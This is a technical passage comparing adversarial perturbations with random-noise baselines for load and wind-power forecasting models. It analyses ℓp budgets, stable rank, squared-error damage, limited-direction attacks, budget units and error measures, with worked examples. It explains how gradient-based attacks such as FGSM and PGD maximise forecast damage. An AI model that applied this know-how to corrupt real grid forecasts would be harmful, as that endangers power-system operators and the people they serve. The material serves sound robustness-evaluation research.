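Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker copies the signs of the gradient and shifts the forecast by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Random signs give a shift of $\varepsilon\sum_i s_ig_i$, where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1. Squaring this sum produces the terms $g_i^2$, plus cross terms such as $s_1s_2g_1g_2$ that average to zero because the signs are independent. The root-mean-square shift is therefore $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and the ratio is

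$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

It equals √d if all the weights have the same size and 1 if a single reading has all the weight. Three simple load models with 96 readings show the range. The first forecasts the average of the window. The second gives the latest reading a weight of about one half and halves the weight at each step back. The third repeats the latest reading.

| Model | Root-mean-square shift, random ±40 MW | Worst shift, ℓ∞ budget of 40 MW | Ratio | Worst shift, ℓ2 budget of 392 MW | Ratio |
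|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the window | 4.1 MW | 40 MW | 9.8 | 40 MW | 9.8 |
| Weights that halve | 23.1 MW | 40 MW | 1.7 | 226 MW | 9.8 |
| Latest reading repeated | 40 MW | 40 MW | 1 | 392 MW | 9.8 |

Changing 96 readings by ±40 MW each, with random signs, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 392 MW. It causes the same root-mean-square shift as noise of that length in a random direction, so one column of noise results covers both budgets. Against the third model, an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can add all 392 MW to the latest reading, whereas the ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any reading to 40 MW.

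The pretrained forecasters that Zhang and colleagues studied respond most to recent readings, so they are more like the second model than the first, and their ℓ∞ ratios could be far below √d. The ratios also depend on the type of noise. Uniform noise between −ε and ε would raise every ℓ∞ ratio by a factor of √3, because it is weaker than random signs.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove a version for every ℓp norm. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, and noise drawn evenly from the whole budget, the ratio is of the order of

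$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p'}=1$$

Setting $p=2$ gives √d again. For $p=\infty$ and weights that point in a random direction, the expression approaches 0.80√d, or about 7.8 with 96 inputs. For $p=1$, which limits the total change, it lies between √d and $d$, and the order of the models reverses. In the regression version, an exact calculation gives a ratio of about 7 for the model that averages the window and about 69 for the one that repeats the latest reading. The second ratio is larger because the attacker can put the whole change on the latest reading, the only one that model uses, while the noise spreads it over all 96.

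These calculations all assume that the noise has no preferred direction or that its errors are independent. Franceschi and colleagues also cover Gaussian noise with correlated entries. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the ratio under an ℓ2 budget is of the order of $\|w\|_2/\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2$. For typical weights this is still about √d, but particular combinations of noise and weights can give very different ratios. Suppose a badly calibrated meter reads 40 MW too high throughout the window. The averaging model's forecast rises by 40 MW, as much as under the best ℓ∞ attack. A model whose weights add up to zero, because it uses only differences between readings, is unaffected.

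### Forecasts with several steps

For a 24-hour forecast, the damage is the ℓ2 size of the change in all 24 values. If $J$ is the Jacobian and $\sigma_{\max}$ its largest singular value, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε changes the forecast by $\varepsilon\sigma_{\max}$. Under noise of the same length, each hour's mean square shift is $\varepsilon^2/d$ times the squared length of that hour's row of $J$. Adding up the rows gives $\varepsilon^2\|J\|_F^2/d$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $J$. The ratio is therefore

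$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,\|J\|_F/\sqrt d}=\sqrt{\frac dr},\qquad r=\frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

Mathematicians call $r$ the *stable rank*. Since $\|J\|_F^2$ also equals the sum of the squared singular values, $r$ is roughly the number of independent input directions that the model stretches about as much as the one it stretches most. The stable rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). The ordinary rank cannot exceed the number of inputs or outputs, and the stable rank can be far lower. For example, if each singular value is half the one before it, $r$ stays below 4/3 however many singular values there are.

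The two-day forecaster of Alfeld and colleagues has singular values of about 0.92 and 0.50, so $r$ is 1.29 and the ratio of directed to random change is √(2/1.29), or 1.24. With a budget of 0.1, noise changes the forecast by a root-mean-square 0.074, compared with 0.092 for the directed change found by power iteration.

For a load model with 96 readings and 24 forecasts, $r$ lies between 1 and 24, so the ratio lies between 2 and 9.8. A model that makes the same forecast for every hour has a stable rank of 1 and a ratio of 9.8. A model that repeats yesterday's 24 values as tomorrow's forecast has a stable rank of 24, because it copies each value to a separate output. Three quarters of the noise's squared length still falls on the 72 older readings, which this model ignores, so the ratio is 2.

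If the model used only those 24 values, the ratio would be 1, because every perturbation of length ε would change the forecast by exactly ε. The attacker would then gain nothing by knowing the model. The ratio can be 1 only when the model has at least as many outputs as inputs and stretches every input direction equally.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses the identity $\|J\|_F^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|Js\|_2^2$, where $s$ is a vector of random signs. A researcher can therefore estimate $\|J\|_F$ by adding small multiples of such vectors to the input and recording the changes in the forecast. Combining this estimate with power iteration for $\sigma_{\max}$ gives the stable rank without storing $J$.

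The identity also bounds the ratio under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Random signs of size $\varepsilon$ cause a root-mean-square change of $\varepsilon\|J\|_F$ in the forecast, and an attacker can cause at least that much. No allowed perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so none can change the forecast by more than $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sigma_{\max}$. The ratio therefore lies between 1 and $\sqrt{d/r}$.

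### First-order and second-order damage

These ratios compare distances from the clean forecast. The gap between directed changes and noise is much larger when measured by squared error against the true value, because noise sometimes moves a forecast closer to the truth.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give an exact formula for the squared error of a linear model under attack. With weights β, a clean error of $e=y-\beta^\top x$ and an ℓp budget of ε,

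$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\beta^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q\big)^2\Big],\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

By Hölder's inequality, the shift $\beta^\top\delta$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q$ in either direction, and the one-step attacks described earlier reach that limit. The attacker can therefore add any amount between $-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q$ and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q$ to the forecast. The squared error is largest at whichever end of this range puts the forecast further from the true value.

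Suppose noise η instead adds an independent error with mean zero and variance σ² to each input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[(e-\beta^\top\eta)^2\big]=e^2-2e\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^\top\eta]+\mathbb{E}[(\beta^\top\eta)^2]=e^2+\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2$$

Shifting a forecast by $s$ changes its squared error from $e^2$ to $(e+s)^2 = e^2 + 2es + s^2$. With random noise, the middle term averages to zero because shifts towards the truth cancel shifts away from it. An attacker always shifts the forecast away from the truth, so the term does not cancel. If $S=\varepsilon\|\beta\|_q$ is the largest shift the attacker can cause, the attack adds $2|e|S+S^2$ to the squared error. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the first term dominates and the damage is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, whereas damage from noise is proportional to the square of its size. Halving both perturbations therefore roughly halves the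 damage from a small attack but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter.

With 100 inputs and an ℓ2 budget, the worst-case output shift is 10 times the root-mean-square shift from noise. Suppose the clean error is 1, the worst-case shift is 0.5 and the root-mean-square shift from noise is therefore 0.05. The attack raises the squared error from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25, while noise raises it on average to 1 + 0.05² = 1.0025. The increase from the attack, 1.25, is 500 times the increase from noise, 0.0025.

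If ρ is the ratio of the output shifts, the ratio of the increases in squared error is

$$\rho^2\Big(1+\frac{2|e|}{S}\Big)$$

In the example, this ratio is 100 × 5 = 500. A budget ten times smaller would raise it to 100 × 41 = 4,100, although neither perturbation would then do much harm. A better model, with a clean error of 0.1, would lower it from 500 to 140. The ratio can therefore fall because the model has become more accurate, even if its sensitivity has not changed. If error is measured against the clean forecast, $e$ is zero and the ratio is ρ², or 100.

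The contrast is even stronger for mean absolute error, which the attack raises from 1 to 1.5. Noise that shifts the forecast up or down with equal probability, and never by more than 1, leaves it at exactly 1. If mean absolute error doesn't increase in a noise test, that may therefore mean only that the noise was small compared with the errors the model already made.

In a real dataset the clean error varies from one example to the next. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, state the result for Gaussian data and any norm. If $R$ is the clean mean squared error, the error under attack is

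$$R+S^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,S\sqrt R$$

With $R=1$ and $S=0.5$, this gives 2.05, slightly less than the 2.25 for an error of exactly 1. The result is lower because the average absolute value of a normally distributed error is only about 80% of its root-mean-square value, which makes the first-order term smaller.

Both pairs of researchers then drop the first-order term to simplify their analysis. Ribeiro and Schön show that the mean squared error under attack is always between 1 and 2 times $R+S^2$. This is accurate enough for their purpose of finding out when the error stays small and when it grows without limit, but not for measuring the increase caused by a small attack. With an error of exactly 1 and $S=0.01$, the squared error under attack is 1.0201, while the approximation $R+S^2$ gives 1.0001. The approximation underestimates the total by only 2% but the increase by a factor of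 about 200.

Noise also causes only second-order damage on average in a neural network, if the network and the loss are smooth. The first-order change in the loss is its gradient multiplied by the perturbation, and this averages to zero when the noise is symmetric. An attack causes first-order damage wherever the gradient is nonzero.

Ribeiro and Schön use their formula to show that a model can become more accurate and more vulnerable at the same time. In their example, each of $m$ features equals $y/\sqrt m$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. No single feature predicts $y$ well, but a model that gives every feature a weight of $1/\sqrt m$ has a mean squared error of only $1/m$. Its weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of √m. With changes of up to 0.05 per feature, the formulas give:

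| Features | Clean squared error | With random signs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 25.1 |

The last figure is less alarming when the change is compared with the size of the features. A typical feature value is about 0.14 with 100 features and 0.014 with 10,000, so in the larger model a change of 0.05 is several times the typical value. If the budget shrinks in proportion, to 0.005, the squared error under attack is 0.26, slightly lower than with 100 features. The ratio of the worst shift to the shift from noise still rises from 10 to 100, because the noise now has almost no effect.

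The damage also depends on which norm limits the size of the attack. In one simulation, Ribeiro and Schön kept adding features to a model that already had more weights than training examples. As they did, the error under ℓ2 attack fell, while the error under ℓ∞ attack rose. The ℓ2 norm of the fitted weights shrank, but the ℓ1 norm did not.

### Attacks with limited freedom

An attacker who can choose among only some directions falls between random noise and a full attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calls this the *semi-random* case. It picks $m$ directions at random and lets the attacker use any combination of them. With $m=1$ the direction is random, and with $m=d$, the input dimension, the attack is unrestricted.

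They prove that when a perturbation is confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the smallest one that changes a classifier's label is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as the unrestricted attack. Pure noise corresponds to m = 1, so in an image with 150,000 values it would have to be nearly 400 times as long.

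They proved this for classifiers, but the linear case carries over to regression. The attacker can use only the part of the gradient that lies within the chosen directions. Call this part $Pg$, where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. The best allowed perturbation points along $Pg$ and shifts the forecast by $\varepsilon\|Pg\|_2$. A random projection keeps, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of a vector's squared length, so

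$$\text{worst shift with }m\text{ random directions}\approx\varepsilon\|g\|_2\sqrt{\frac md}$$

An attacker limited to m random directions out of d can cause a shift √(d/m) times smaller than the unrestricted shift and √m times larger than the shift from noise. With 24 random directions out of 96, that is about half the unrestricted shift and nearly five times the shift from noise. The exact share of the unrestricted shift depends on which directions are drawn, but the projection bounds in the 2016 paper guarantee that it is between 29% and 70% with at least 90% probability.

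Trial and error shifts the forecast much less than the best perturbation of the same size. The best of 100 random perturbations moves it in the attacker's chosen direction by about 2.5 times the root-mean-square shift from random noise. With 96 inputs, that is about a quarter of the largest possible shift, roughly what an attacker could achieve with the best combination of six random directions.

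Controlling 24 randomly chosen readings differs slightly from controlling 24 random directions. For the model that averages the window, the attacker still gets half the full shift. For the model that repeats the latest reading, the attacker has a 25% chance of controlling that reading and getting the full shift, and otherwise gets no shift. The mean squared shift is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

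For nonlinear classifiers, the semi-random theorem also requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure how much the boundary curves by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it from either side, which shrinks as the boundary bends more tightly. If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, the theorem requires this radius to be at least 500 times the distance from the data point to the boundary.

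They could not measure this curvature directly in high dimensions, so they tested the prediction instead. They used 1,000 images for each of four image networks and let the attacker use between 1% and 25% of the dimensions. The perturbations were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as √(d/m) predicts. This is good evidence that the boundaries were flat enough in the directions that mattered. It is weaker evidence about forecasters, which the experiment did not test and whose outputs have no boundary.

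### When the local picture fails

Comparing an attack with noise at a fixed budget requires a weaker assumption about the model's shape than the classifier tests do. Noise must be about √d times as large as the attack to change a label, and this estimate assumes that the decision boundary is nearly flat over that whole distance. In regression, both perturbations have length ε, so the model needs to be nearly linear only within that distance.

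Even so, a small amount of curvature can greatly change the effect of noise. With 96 inputs and an ℓ2 budget, the linear effect of noise is only about 10% of the worst shift. If the model departs from its linear approximation by up to 10% of the worst shift anywhere within the budget, the attacker still gets at least 90% of the predicted damage, but the damage from noise could double. The guaranteed ratio of attack damage to noise damage then falls from 9.8 to about 4.5.

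Curvature can widen the gap or remove it. At a clean input where the gradient is zero, the forecast changes only through squared and higher terms. If the change depends on the sum of the squares of all 96 input changes, every direction does the same damage, so the ratio of the worst shift to the root-mean-square shift from noise is 1. If it depends on the square of a single weighted sum, an attacker can align the whole perturbation with those weights, and the ratio is 56. The formula √d gives about 9.8, which is too high for the first model and too low for the second.

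*Saturation* occurs when an output stops responding because it has reached a limit. Suppose a cap on the model that averages 96 readings limits changes in its forecast to 60 MW in either direction. With changes of 40 MW per reading, the ratio is still 9.8. At 150 MW, noise with random signs causes a root-mean-square shift of about 15 MW, but the cap limits the attack's shift to 60 MW, so the ratio drops to 3.9. Larger budgets would reduce it further, because the shift from noise can keep growing after the attack has reached the limit. A low ratio at a large budget can be a sign of saturation. Testing several budgets will reveal it, since halving ε halves both shifts in the linear range.

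The size of the linear range depends on the network. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers were considerably more linear around the data than normally trained ones.

Daniely and Mehalel prove a result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole input. Their networks compute a single number and use its sign as the label, so the proof is really about moving a numerical output past zero. They show that with high probability the output at the clean input has a size of at most $a$, its gradient has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient over that distance moves the output by at least

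$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so the attacker can flip the sign. One can also show that a single gradient step is enough with at least 95% probability. If most of the inputs are not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$. For an input with a million values, that is about a thousandth of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the network.

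The theorem covers untrained networks with random weights. It also assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar argument works for ReLU. Training changes the weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained forecaster stays nearly linear over the same distance.

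## Measuring the size of the change and the damage done

Comparing an attack with random noise requires measuring the size of each input change and the damage it does. Several measures of size and of damage are in common use, and switching between them can change the reported gap between the attack and the noise severalfold, even for the same model.

### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Experimenters often give the attack and the noise the same ε, but that doesn't make them the same size. For the load model with 96 readings and an ℓ∞ budget of 40 MW, an FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, or 392 MW. Uniform noise between −40 and 40 MW mostly makes smaller changes, so its length is only about ε√(d/3), or 226 MW. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 MW is about as long as the FGSM perturbation but exceeds the limit. It typically changes about 30 of the 96 readings by more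 than 40 MW, and one of them by more than 100 MW. Clipping those changes to 40 MW, or scaling down the whole noise vector until its largest entry is 40 MW, keeps the noise within the limit but makes it shorter.

For the model that averages the window, the attack shifts the forecast by 40 MW. The ratio then depends on the baseline:

| Noise baseline | Typical ℓ2 length | Root-mean-square shift | Attack shift ÷ noise shift |
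|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs, ±40 MW | 392 MW | 4.1 MW | 9.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 40 MW | 392 MW | 4.1 MW | 9.8 |
| The same, clipped at ±40 MW | 282 MW | 2.9 MW | 13.6 |
| Uniform, −40 to 40 MW | 226 MW | 2.4 MW | 17 |
| Gaussian, shrunk to a largest entry of 40 MW | about 150 MW | 1.5 MW | about 26 |

The last method, rescaling the noise by its largest entry, produces weaker noise as the input grows, because the largest of many random draws tends to be larger and the other values are shrunk more. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) seem to have used it in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, as their description suggests. One of their models reads five weather maps of 100 × 85 wind speeds, or 42,500 values. If they did rescale the noise this way, its ℓ2 length was less than a quarter of that of an attack that uses the full budget on every value.

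Uniform noise is a sensible model of the error in a meter with a guaranteed tolerance of 40 MW. To isolate the effect of direction, though, the noise must be the same size as the attack's perturbation. PGD can change some readings by less than the limit, and attacks that penalise the size of the perturbation often do. One simple baseline takes the attack's perturbation and flips the sign of each entry at random. This changes the same readings by the same amounts, so the perturbation has the same size in every norm but no longer follows the gradient.

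Limits on the data cause a similar problem. A solar farm's output cannot fall below zero or exceed its capacity, so an experimenter has to clip noisy readings to that range. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, point out that clipping makes the noise smaller than intended. Suppose four readings, as fractions of capacity, are (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9), and the noise is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), with a length of 0.4. After clipping, the actual change is (0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1), with a length of 0.24.

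Rauber and Bethge look for the scale η at which the clipped perturbation has the length the experimenter wanted:

$$\|\operatorname{clip}(x+\eta\delta)-x\|_p=\varepsilon$$

For the ℓ2 norm, let $c_i$ be the distance from reading $i$ to the limit it is moving towards. The squared length is $\sum_i\min(\eta^2\delta_i^2,\,c_i^2)$. Each term grows linearly with η² until its reading reaches the limit, and then stays constant. The algorithm sorts the readings by the value of η² at which they reach their limits, then finds the segment on which the total equals ε² without trial and error.

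In the example, the first reading can't move and the second and fourth can move by only 0.1, so the third has to move by 0.37 to bring the length back to 0.4. The noise then falls mostly on the third reading and would exceed an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. When the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, it may be better to leave the noise clipped and report its actual length.

### The unit of the budget

A budget of 40 MW has a clear physical meaning, but most forecasting studies cover several datasets and scale the budget to each one. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let each reading change by up to 2% of the dataset's mean. Heinrich and colleagues allow 0.15 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022)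 limit the relative ℓ2 norm, $\big(\sum_i(\delta_i/x_i)^2\big)^{1/2}$, which measures each change as a fraction of its reading.

Suppose a load series has a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 750 MW. An ordinary value of ε under each rule would allow the following change to a reading of 8,000 MW:

| Rule | Series recorded in megawatts | Same series recorded in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the mean | 160 MW | 160 MW |
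| 0.15 standard deviations | 113 MW | 113 MW |
| 0.25 × variance | 140,625 MW | 141 MW |
| Relative ℓ2 norm of 0.2, spread evenly over 96 readings | 163 MW | 163 MW |
| Relative ℓ2 norm of 0.2, all on one reading | 1,600 MW | 1,600 MW |

Variance has squared units, so the third rule gives a limit a thousand times larger when the load is recorded in megawatts. The smallest ε that Zhang and colleagues tested was 0.25. The rule is harmless if they first scaled each series to a variance of 1, where variance and standard deviation are equal, or if they meant the standard deviation. Applying the printed formula to unscaled data would give absurdly large limits for some series and negligible ones for others.

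A perturbation size given as a share of the mean depends on where the scale puts zero. For an average temperature of 15 °C, 2% is 0.3 degrees, but it is 5.8 degrees if the same temperature is given in kelvins (about 288). The relative ℓ2 norm has a related weakness, because a small change to a reading near zero uses up the whole budget, and a reading of exactly zero cannot change at all. Random noise also has to match this norm. Yoon and colleagues, who use noise to make forecasters more robust, multiply each reading by $1+\zeta_i$, where $\zeta_i$ is a Gaussian draw, so larger readings get proportionally larger noise.

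The standard deviation avoids these problems, provided that readers know whether it comes from the whole dataset or from a single window. Heinrich and colleagues also explain their budget in physical terms. A change of 0.15 standard deviations is a change in wind speed of about 0.5 metres per second, which, according to the power curve of a common turbine, should never alter the output by more than 10% of the turbine's rated power. This helps with the difficulty Nguyen and Raff raised, that in regression the correct output changes with the input. A real change in wind speed of that size could justify a shift in the forecast of up to 10% of capacity, but not one of 40%.

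Noise studies often use their own units. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark that adds noise to synthetic series, gives the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Its extreme setting is −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal. For the load series, that is a noise standard deviation of about 2,400 MW if the signal's power is its variance around the mean, and about 25,400 MW if the power includes the mean. SynTSBench also tests heavy-tailed Lévy stable noise, which generally has infinite variance, so comparing its size with an attack's requires a measure other than standard deviation, such as the median absolute change.

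### Which readings change

One norm may not be enough to measure a perturbation to a time series. Zhang and colleagues set two limits, $\|\delta\|_0\le rL$ and $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of altered readings, $L$ is the length of the window and $r$ is the share the attacker may alter. With their usual window of 128 readings and $r$ = 0.25, the attack changes the last 32 readings.

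The noise baseline should then change 32 readings too, but the result depends on which ones. In the load model whose weights halve with each step into the past, the ratio is still 1.7 if the attack and the random signs both change only the latest 24 readings. If the random signs instead fall on 24 readings picked at random, the typical shift from noise halves and the ratio rises to 3.5. This doubling comes from knowing where the model is sensitive, and someone who guesses that recent readings matter most doesn't need a gradient for that. Running both baselines shows how much of the attack's advantage comes from choosing which readings to change and how much comes from choosing the signs.

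Some attackers also choose when to attack. *INTARG* attacks a continuously running forecaster only at selected time steps and computes the error on those steps alone. Including the unaltered forecasts would dilute the measured effect. If every forecast has a squared error of 1 and an attack raises one in ten to 4, the average rises only to 1.3.

An attack on selected time steps can seem more damaging than it is if the attacker picks steps at which the model would have been wrong anyway. INTARG equalises the attack rate between its own method and a rival that attacks every step, so the number of altered steps is balanced, but the steps may still differ in how hard they are to predict. Reporting the clean error and the error under random noise on the same steps would show how much of the damage came from the adversarial perturbation.

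### Average noise and the worst of many draws

Heinrich and colleagues draw Gaussian noise 100 times and keep the draw that most degrades the forecast. This is a random search, like the one by Alfeld and colleagues. It requires running the model on every draw, and it also requires the true values if the experimenter measures error against them.

When the shifts follow a bell curve, the largest shift in the attacker's direction grows slowly with the number of draws:

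| Draws | Expected largest shift, in multiples of the root-mean-square shift |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

With 96 readings and an ℓ2 budget, a directed attack reaches 9.8 on this scale, only 3.9 times the worst of 100 random draws. The worst of N draws is the right baseline for testing whether a directed search finds more damaging perturbations than a random one.

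In such a comparison, N should match the number of times the attack runs the model. Heinrich and colleagues pair 100 draws with 100 PGD steps, which is about right, although each PGD step also computes a gradient. A query-only attack by Zhang and colleagues is limited to 500 queries. It estimates the gradient with two queries per reading, so with 128 readings it needs 256 queries per gradient and can't complete two. The worst of 500 random draws is typically about 3.0 times the root-mean-square shift, so an attack that did no better than that would have no advantage over random noise.

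"Worst of 100" can mean the worst of 100 noise draws for each test window or the worst of 100 complete runs over the dataset. With 1,000 test windows, choosing the worst draw for each window raises the average error considerably. Choosing the worst complete run raises it very little, because an average over 1,000 windows hardly varies from run to run.

A noise test does not measure the worst case, however many draws it uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Noise still belongs in an attack study as a minimum standard, because a gradient attack that does less damage than noise of the same size has clearly failed to find the most damaging change. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024)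 quotes the checklist item "Attack with random noise of the correct norm" from Carlini and colleagues, and criticises the evaluation of Sabre, an image-classifier defence, for omitting this test.

### Noise with the attack's spectrum

Independent noise spreads its strength evenly over all frequencies, whereas an attack on a forecaster may consist mostly of slow drifts or daily waves. To separate the effect of frequency from that of timing, an experimenter can take the Fourier transform of the attack's perturbation, shift each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and transform back. The resulting noise has the same spectrum and ℓ2 length as the attack. Its largest entry may differ, so the experimenter needs to check any ℓ∞ limit separately.

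For the model that averages the window, the best ℓ∞ attack adds 40 MW to every reading. A constant is the same at every time, so the matched noise can only randomise its sign, adding or subtracting 40 MW throughout. Either way the forecast shifts by 40 MW, and the ratio falls from 9.8 to 1. If a model's weights instead follow a 24-hour wave, the best ℓ2 attack is the same wave. Shifting that wave by a random time gives a root-mean-square effect of about 71% of the attack's, for a ratio of 1.4.

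In both cases, nearly all of the attack's advantage over independent noise comes from its frequency. But noise with the attack's spectrum contains some information about the model, so it should be used in addition to independent noise. Noise with the spectrum of recorded sensor errors would be a realistic alternative.

Ayachi (2024), in *Assessing Forecasting Model Robustness Through Curvature-Based Noise Perturbations*, proposes another kind of structured noise. The method computes how sharply a series bends at each point, adds random amounts to this curvature and reconstructs the series. The noise's strength is measured in units of curvature, so it can't be matched directly to a limit on perturbation size in megawatts, and Ayachi does not compare it with an attack. The results are also hard to interpret because the text describes two neural networks, an LSTM and a transformer, as more robust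 than two statistical models, but the table shows the neural networks' errors rising the most on one of the two datasets.

### Measures of forecast error

Suppose a forecast covers $T$ steps, with true values $y_t$ and predictions $\hat y_t$. The most common measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and its square root (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat y_t-y_t|,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y_t)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

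MAE and RMSE are in the units of the series, and MSE is in squared units. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an attack that concentrates its damage on one hour raises MSE more than one that spreads the same total absolute error over the day.

None of the three can be compared between series of different scales. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that an attack raised MAE from 0.012 to 0.069 on San Francisco traffic data and from 379 to 380 on US births. The absolute increase was about 20 times as large for births, but the births error rose by only 0.3%, while the traffic error became nearly six times as large.

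The normalised MAE divides by the size of the true values:

$$\text{NMAE}=\frac{\sum_t|\hat y_t-y_t|}{\sum_t|y_t|}$$

Yoon and colleagues use a close relative, the *normalised deviation*, which adds up the errors over many series $k$ and over a chosen set $H$ of forecast steps:

$$\text{ND}_H=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{h\in H}|\hat y_{k,h}-r_{k,h}|}{\sum_k\sum_{h\in H}|r_{k,h}|}$$

Here $r$ is a reference, either the true value or the model's own earlier forecast, and $H$ makes it possible to score only the steps that the attacker targeted. Because the sums run over all series before the division, large series count more than small ones. Both measures also have the same weakness as the mean-based budget: they depend on the zero point of the scale and become very large when the true values are close to zero.

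Many forecasters predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. For these, researchers use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and the true outcome is $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where the second term is 1 if $z$ has reached the true outcome and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is the absolute error. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 7,400 and 7,600 MW and the load turns out to be 7,500. The squared difference is 0.25 over a range of 200 MW, so the score is 50 MW. If an attack spreads the two possibilities to 7,300 and 7,700, the score doubles to 100 MW. The mean forecast is exactly right both times, so its MAE would show no damage.

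### Error and displacement

All of these measures can compare a perturbed forecast with the truth or with the clean forecast. The distance from the clean forecast is the *displacement*. By the triangle inequality,

$$\text{MAE}(\hat y^{\text{adv}},y)-\text{MAE}(\hat y,y)\;\le\;\text{MAE}(\hat y^{\text{adv}},\hat y)$$

so a perturbation can never add more to the MAE than it displaces the forecast. It adds exactly that much when every step moves directly away from the truth. The same bound holds for RMSE but not for MSE. Displacement measures how sensitive the model is, and the added error measures how much accuracy it loses.

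For a probabilistic forecast, Yoon and colleagues measure displacement with the *Wasserstein distance*, which for a single quantity is the average absolute difference between the matching quantiles of two distributions. In the last example, the lower half of the distribution moved down by 100 MW and the upper half moved up by the same amount, so the distance is 100 MW.

In noise tests, the noise may affect the values used for scoring as well as the inputs. SynTSBench therefore reports two errors, one against the noisy observations and one against the underlying signal. If the observations contain independent noise with variance σ², the expected MSE against them is σ² higher than against the signal, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to get worse as σ rises. If an experimenter adds noise to a whole series before splitting it into inputs and targets, then compares the result with an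 attack on the inputs alone, the comparison would overstate the damage from noise.

### One set of forecasts, four measures

The following invented forecasts cover four hours. The noise shifts each hour's forecast by 10 MW, usually away from the true value, while the attack always shifts it away, by 40 MW.

| Load in MW | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 7,400 | 7,500 | 7,600 | 7,500 |
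| Clean forecast | 7,420 | 7,490 | 7,630 | 7,480 |
| Forecast with noise | 7,430 | 7,480 | 7,640 | 7,490 |
| Forecast under attack | 7,460 | 7,450 | 7,670 | 7,440 |

Taking damage as the increase over the clean value gives four adversarial-to-noise ratios:

| Measure | Clean | Noise | Attack | Adversarial-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean displacement | 0 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| RMSE | 21.2 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 6.4 |
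| MAE | 20 | 25 | 60 | 8.0 |
| MSE | 450 | 750 | 3,650 | 10.7 |

Dividing the total errors instead of the increases would give a ratio of 2.4 for MAE, because both totals include the model's 20 MW error on unperturbed inputs. Normalising the MAE does not change the ratio, since the errors under noise and under attack are divided by the same number.

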